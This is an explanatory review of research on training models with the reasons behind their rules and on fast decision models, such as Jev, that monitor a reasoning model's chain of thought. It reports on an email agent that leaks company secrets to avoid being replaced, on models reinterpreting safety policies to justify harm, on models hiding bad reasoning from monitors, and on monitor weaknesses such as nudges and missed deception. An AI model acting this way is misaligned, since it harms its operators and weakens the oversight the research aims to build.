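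In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues provide evidence that adding explanations or detail to rules can reduce rationalisation. They compared three specifications with the same five rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm, at rates of 20% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Adding explanations of the rules reduced these rates to 2% and 0%, while adding detailed subrules reduced them to 12% and 2%.

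Their main method has the model learn about the specification, including the reasons for it, from a large set of documents before any fine-tuning on examples. They tested it on an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for instance, leaking company secrets. These are the average rates of harmful action:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 68% | 54% |
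| Fine-tuning on reasoning and answers | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The method in the middle row uses the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's full method. With much more fine-tuning data, the middle-row method also caught up on Qwen3-32B.

Training a model on answers that give reasons can help even without a hidden chain of thought. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation to act unethically, but its rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated better answers by adding instructions to the prompt and deleting them before training, much as OpenAI does with its specification. These answers more often explained the ethical reasons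 for the choice, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The explanations were part of the reply to the user, because extended thinking was switched off in the training data. Some of the apparent benefit of slow thinking may therefore come from training on good reasons.

Inspecting a model's reasoning is less dependable than correction. Yuan and colleagues removed the decision from a model's chains of thought and had another model predict what the first would recommend. It recognised about 97% of the chains that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, many of which read like balanced lists of pros and cons. Penalising bad thoughts can also make the text less informative, since models can learn to hide them. According to Herd, OpenAI avoids this in reinforcement learning by having its judge score only the final response.

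The reviewer also needs some independence from the reasoning under review. Herd observes that people asked whether they really want to carry out their own plan usually say yes, and recommends giving the review to a different model, or at least to a fresh copy that has seen less of the conversation.

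## Fast decision models that watch a slow reasoner

A separate reviewer can be much faster than the model it reviews. In autumn 2026, several companies released decision models, some of which are sold as "System One" models. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option in one pass, without generating text. In October, researchers used one to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought as it was being written. This reverses the usual template, in which a slow component checks a fast one.

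### Bounded questions, one-pass answers

The best-known decision model is Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI. A developer sends Jev some text and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three kinds of question. For a "Choice", Jev picks from a list; for a "Score", it rates the text on a scale; and for a "Noul", it gives the probability that a statement is true. In an example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible.

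TypeSafe recommends "gut-check" questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and tells developers to split up anything harder. To rate a startup's pitch, a developer would ask separately about the market, the technology and what sets the company apart, then combine the scores with their own formula. ThinkSum did much the same with GPT-3's probabilities in 2022. The developer deliberates in advance, by choosing the questions and the formula.

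Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, reports that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return an option the developer didn't list. It can still give a high probability to the wrong option.

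OpenAI followed in October with the Decisions API, which *Release* (Willison, 2026) calls "Jev-style" because it has the same three kinds of question. It costs 10 cents per million input tokens and also accepts images. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary language model, so by Roitman's labels the same model is System 1 when it answers without writing and System 2 when it writes. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API is up to ten times as fast as getting a written answer from Luna. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the software company Datadog uses the API to score the risk of commands that AI agents have written.

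Microsoft adapted a Chinese open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make Microsoft-Decision-1. Roitman lists several open versions, including Laya, Tachyone and OpenJev-RLCD.

Most open language models can answer in this way without retraining. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, give each option a short label, end the prompt where the answer should begin, and read off the probability of each label as the next token. They then rescale these so that they add up to 1:

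p(option *k*) = P(label *k*) / ∑ⱼ P(label *j*)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, and the rest goes to other tokens, the probability of "yes" counting only those two answers is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

### Which decisions they get right

Chen and colleagues gave 30 models a benchmark of 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug. These are some of the decision models' accuracies on the 87 tasks that ask for a judgment about a given text:

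| | All 87 tasks | Safety | Judging models' answers | Routing | Forecasting | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B (open) | 73.0% | 85.1% | 68.4% | 66.5% | 43.8% | 228 ms |
| Jev | 72.6% | 86.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% | 44.1% | 321 ms |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.9% | 82.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 40.7% | 304 ms |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 68.6% | 81.0% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 48.3% | 140 ms |

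Jev did slightly better than GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model that scored 71.2% when it wrote its answers out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.1% at its lowest reasoning setting, but cost about 70 times as much as a fast model. Reasoning also helped open models. Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.6% with a few hundred reasoning tokens per question.

Judging answers and routing, two of the columns, are tasks that a control layer does, and the decision models got them right only about two-thirds of the time. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer options. Still, a monitor with this accuracy would need a controller that doesn't act on a single reading.

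Decision models did worst on tasks that required a series of choices. Jev correctly answered 67.8% of questions about single steps in an agent's work, level with two other models. But on long tasks such as web shopping and coding, the four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B, an open language model. Chen and colleagues turned Gemma's reasoning off and read its choices from a single pass, as they did for the decision models, so its advantage probably comes from size or training rather than slow thinking.

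### What a probability of 0.7 is worth

A controller uses the probabilities as well as the answers. TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to make answers with a stated probability of 80% right about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score,

∑ₒ (p(*o*) − t(*o*))²

where t(*o*) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 scores 0.08 if the answer is yes and 1.28 if it is no, and lower is better. Jev averaged 0.349 and OpenAI's API 0.424. By this measure, the strongest decision models also did better than the fast language models from closed providers.

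Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model. Two companies can define spam identically and receive very different mail, yet Jev returns the same probability for the same message. Suppose that a probability of 0.7 is accurate for a certain kind of message when half of all mail is spam. The odds are then 7 to 3. At a company where only a tenth of the mail is spam, and spam and genuine messages otherwise look the same, the odds should be

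(7/3) × (1/9) = 7/27

which is a probability of about 0.21. Jev has no way of telling which company sent the message. Molas recommends treating its outputs as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled examples.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) supports this. Jev sorted each message into one of 77 categories. When its stated probability was 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time, but when it was between 0.6 and 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time. Islam then used 50 labelled messages to fit a "temperature", a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This cut the calibration error by a third.

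### Preselected groceries

In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) found another weakness by repeating Halimeh and colleagues' shopping experiment with three decision models. A modified browser program showed each model the page's text and clickable elements, then carried out the most probable option. Each model made 600 shopping trips.

| | No nudge | Product already selected | Customer satisfaction label |
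|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 47–49% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Microsoft's Decision-1 | 47–49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 47–49% | 99.4% | 96% |

All three followed the default more than the label, as Kaltenpoth and colleagues had predicted from dual-process theory. They contrast this result with that of language models at high reasoning, which followed the label more often.

But language models with reasoning switched off had also followed the label slightly more often than the default. If a lack of reasoning caused the System 1 pattern, those models should have shown it too. Another possible explanation is that keeping a preselected product takes no click, while changing it takes one, so a program that picks one click at a time may move on to the next page. Kaltenpoth and colleagues acknowledge that the browser software and the instructions differed between the two studies, so the comparison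 can't establish whether a lack of reasoning caused the pattern.

What a decision model reads can steer it. A shop could sell such an agent a particular brand of milk just by ticking the box for that brand in advance.

### A running score

Developers mostly use decision models as gates. The recruitment company Jack & Jill, for example, has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for a closer look. In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that a gate does nothing once the slow model has started work. In their system, Jev keeps reading the reasoning model's output until that model finishes.

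They test it on two bad habits, overthinking and answering questions that have no answer because they lack information or contradict themselves. For each habit, they write a statement for Jev to judge, a reminder for the reasoning model, and an action that ends the reasoning. The statement for overthinking is that the reasoning has reached a final answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific concern. The statement for unanswerable questions is that the reasoning has identified the problem but is still working toward a definite answer.

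Both statements describe things a reader can see in the text, so Jev doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right, which it may be unable to do. They also stop being true when the model changes its approach, so later readings show whether the reminder worked.

The system repeats these steps:

1. The reasoning model writes 256 tokens, continues to the end of the line (at most 128 more tokens), and pauses.
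2. Jev receives the question, the most recent reasoning and the statement, about 2,000 tokens in all, and returns the probability *p* that the statement is true.
3. A short program updates a score, *S* ← max(0, *S* + logit *p*), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. The first time *S* rises above 0, the program inserts the reminder and resets *S* to 0.
5. If *S* later reaches a threshold *h*, the program ends the reasoning. If *S* drops back to 0 first, the episode is over, and a new rise brings a new reminder.

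The logit is positive when *p* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, and it grows quickly near 1. If Jev returns *p* = 0.7, the logit is 0.85, so *S* becomes positive and the program inserts the reminder. If the next reading is 0.6, *S* rises from 0 to 0.41. The overthinking threshold for one of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, was 0.25, so the program would end its reasoning. The threshold for the other, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was 1.5, so that model would continue until three more readings of 0.6, or one of 0.75, stopped it.

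The rule is a version of the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting lasting changes. The separation of monitoring from control comes from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, but the formula and thresholds do not come from psychology.

Qian and colleagues give this example. A 20-metre pole "got cut for many pieces" in a way that left it 30% shorter, and the question is how long the longest piece is. Left alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote "Wait" 694 times and ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens without answering. With the monitor, it went as follows:

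| Tokens written | *p* | *S* | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 0.22 | 0 | none |
| 554 | 0.75 | 1.10 | reminder, *S* reset to 0 |
| next pause | 0.87 | 1.90 | none |
| 1,189 | 0.90 | 4.10 | reasoning ended (threshold 3) |

After the reminder, the model reasoned that "many" could mean two and started to calculate the length of each half. The controller then produced the refusal itself by inserting a sentence saying that the problem could not be answered and filling in "I don't know" as the answer. The model added only the reason, that the question doesn't give the number of pieces.

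### Fewer tokens, about the same accuracy

These are the results for overthinking:

| Test (number of questions) | Qwen alone | Qwen with SOMA | Change in tokens | Llama alone | Llama with SOMA | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 95.2% | 95.5% | −42% | 91.2% | 90.8% | −25% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 96.2% | 94.8% | −46% | 90.8% | 90.4% | −20% |
| AIME (60) | 66.7% | 73.3% | −29% | 36.7% | 45.0% | −1% |
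| AMC (40) | 95.0% | 90.0% | −37% | 87.5% | 92.5% | −24% |
| GPQA (198) | 56.6% | 60.1% | −17% | 36.9% | 41.4% | −5% |
| All questions | 91.0% | 91.3% | −36% | 84.4% | 84.8% | −16% |

SOMA saved many tokens on Qwen, and average accuracy stayed about the same. The accuracy changes on single tests are much weaker evidence. Qwen's fall from 95% to 90% on AMC is a difference of two questions, and so is Llama's rise. Llama gained five questions on AIME, but SOMA saved only 1% of the tokens there, so it can't have cut much of the reasoning short. Each model answered each question only once, with some randomness in its choice of words, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

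Other methods don't use an outside monitor. Dynasor-CoT periodically prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer and stops when several in a row agree. On Llama it saved 13% with an accuracy of 85.0%, nearly the same as SOMA. On Qwen it saved only 6%.

Qian and colleagues counted the reasoning model's tokens but not the cost of Jev, and they did not measure waiting time. The published figures allow a rough estimate of both. With SOMA, Qwen wrote about 2,700 tokens per question, 1,500 fewer than without it, and paused about nine times. Nine calls of 2,000 tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent at TypeSafe's price, so monitoring saves money if the reasoning model's tokens cost more than about 50 cents per million. At the median speed in System1-Arena, the nine calls would take about three seconds, so monitoring would also save time unless the reasoning model writes more than 500 tokens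 a second.

### Refusals, right and wrong

On unanswerable questions, the monitor made a bigger difference to the answers themselves. Half of the 1,168 questions in this test had no answer.

| | Qwen alone | Qwen with SOMA | Llama alone | Llama with SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions refused | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
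| Answerable questions refused | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

Most people ask a chatbot far fewer unanswerable questions than this. If a share *u* of questions is unanswerable, SOMA on Qwen adds 16.7*u* correct refusals and loses 3.8(1 − *u*) correct answers per hundred questions. If correct refusals and correct answers count equally, the gain exceeds the loss only when *u* is above about 19% on Qwen, or about 7% on Llama. For a company that considers an invented answer much worse than a needless refusal, SOMA could be worth using at lower shares.

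A rival method, Answering the Unanswerable, trains a probe on the reasoning model's internal activations. On Qwen it refused 86.5% of the unanswerable questions and only 5.0% of the answerable ones, so it did better overall than SOMA. It also refused more of the unanswerable questions on Llama. SOMA is more convenient because it needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

Qian and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately on a subset of the questions. Reminders without the power to end the reasoning barely changed the refusal rate, which went from 72% to 74% on Qwen and from 36% to 32% on Llama. The reminder asks the model to check once more whether it has everything it needs, and the model usually checks and continues as before. The program controlled the model through its ability to stop the reasoning. Similarly, GPT-4's criticism of its own answers had achieved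 little without an outside verifier.

For overthinking, reminders alone saved 16% of Qwen's tokens, compared with 42% for the full system. Without reminders, the safest threshold was 6 instead of 0.25 and the saving fell to 22%, though accuracy was 1.6 points higher. Pausing every 128 tokens instead of 256 saved more tokens on both models but needed 1.5 to 2 times as many calls to Jev.

### Stopping one check too soon

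SOMA resembles the human "feeling of rightness" that Thompson and colleagues studied. Both are quick signals that accompany slow thinking and help determine when it ends, and both can end it too soon.

In one question, Llama had to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, .... The answer is 243/625, but Llama simplified incorrectly and got 81/625. It then began to check its work. Jev returned 0.62, which triggered the reminder, and then 0.85, which raised *S* to 1.73 and ended the reasoning with the wrong answer. In the same run without the interruption, the model found the inconsistency almost at once, Jev's next reading was 0.19, and the final answer was right.

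Jev had judged the statement correctly, because the model was rechecking a final answer without naming a concern. A person's feeling of rightness may be unreliable, but it is about whether the answer is right. SOMA's monitor is designed not to assess correctness, so it can't distinguish a useless check from one that is about to find an error.

The other published failure comes from adding up weak evidence. The task was to find another factor of 3*x*³ − 9*x*² + *kx* − 12, given that it is divisible by *x* − 3. Qwen found the answer, 3*x*² + 4, but its reasoning then raised the possibility that a list of options was missing from the question. Over five readings, *p* stayed between 0.66 and 0.72, and *S* rose to 4.15, above the threshold of 4, so the program refused the question.

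Adding logits treats each reading as independent evidence. Five independent readings of this strength would make the odds about 63 to 1. But Jev rereads most of the same text at every pause, so one ambiguous doubt can count five times. The threshold has to make up for this. To set it for each reasoning model and each habit, Qian and colleagues ran 200 practice questions, counted the right answers that each candidate threshold spoiled, and chose the lowest threshold among those that spoiled the fewest. The chosen thresholds spoiled between one and three answers each, so another 200 questions could well have led to different thresholds.

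A threshold can't correct every error in the monitor, because the reminder always comes when *p* passes 0.5. In five of the six cases that Qian and colleagues describe in detail, the reading that triggered it was between 0.62 and 0.67. In that range, Islam found Jev right 44% of the time. Her test used 77 categories rather than a yes-or-no statement, so the figure may not carry over. If it did, a reading of 0.65 would raise the score by 0.62, whereas the calibrated value of 0.44 would lower it by 0.24.

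A second monitor to watch Jev would raise the same question about itself, as with Gulati and colleagues' System 0. People have to check Jev against a sample of cases whose right answers they know. For mathematics problems, such answers already exist. Qian and colleagues suggest watching for signs that a model is starting to comply with a harmful request. Checking a monitor for that use would require people to read and label chains of thought first. They would also have to repeat the work when either model changes, and TypeSafe has released version 1.14 since the 1.13 that Qian and colleagues cite.
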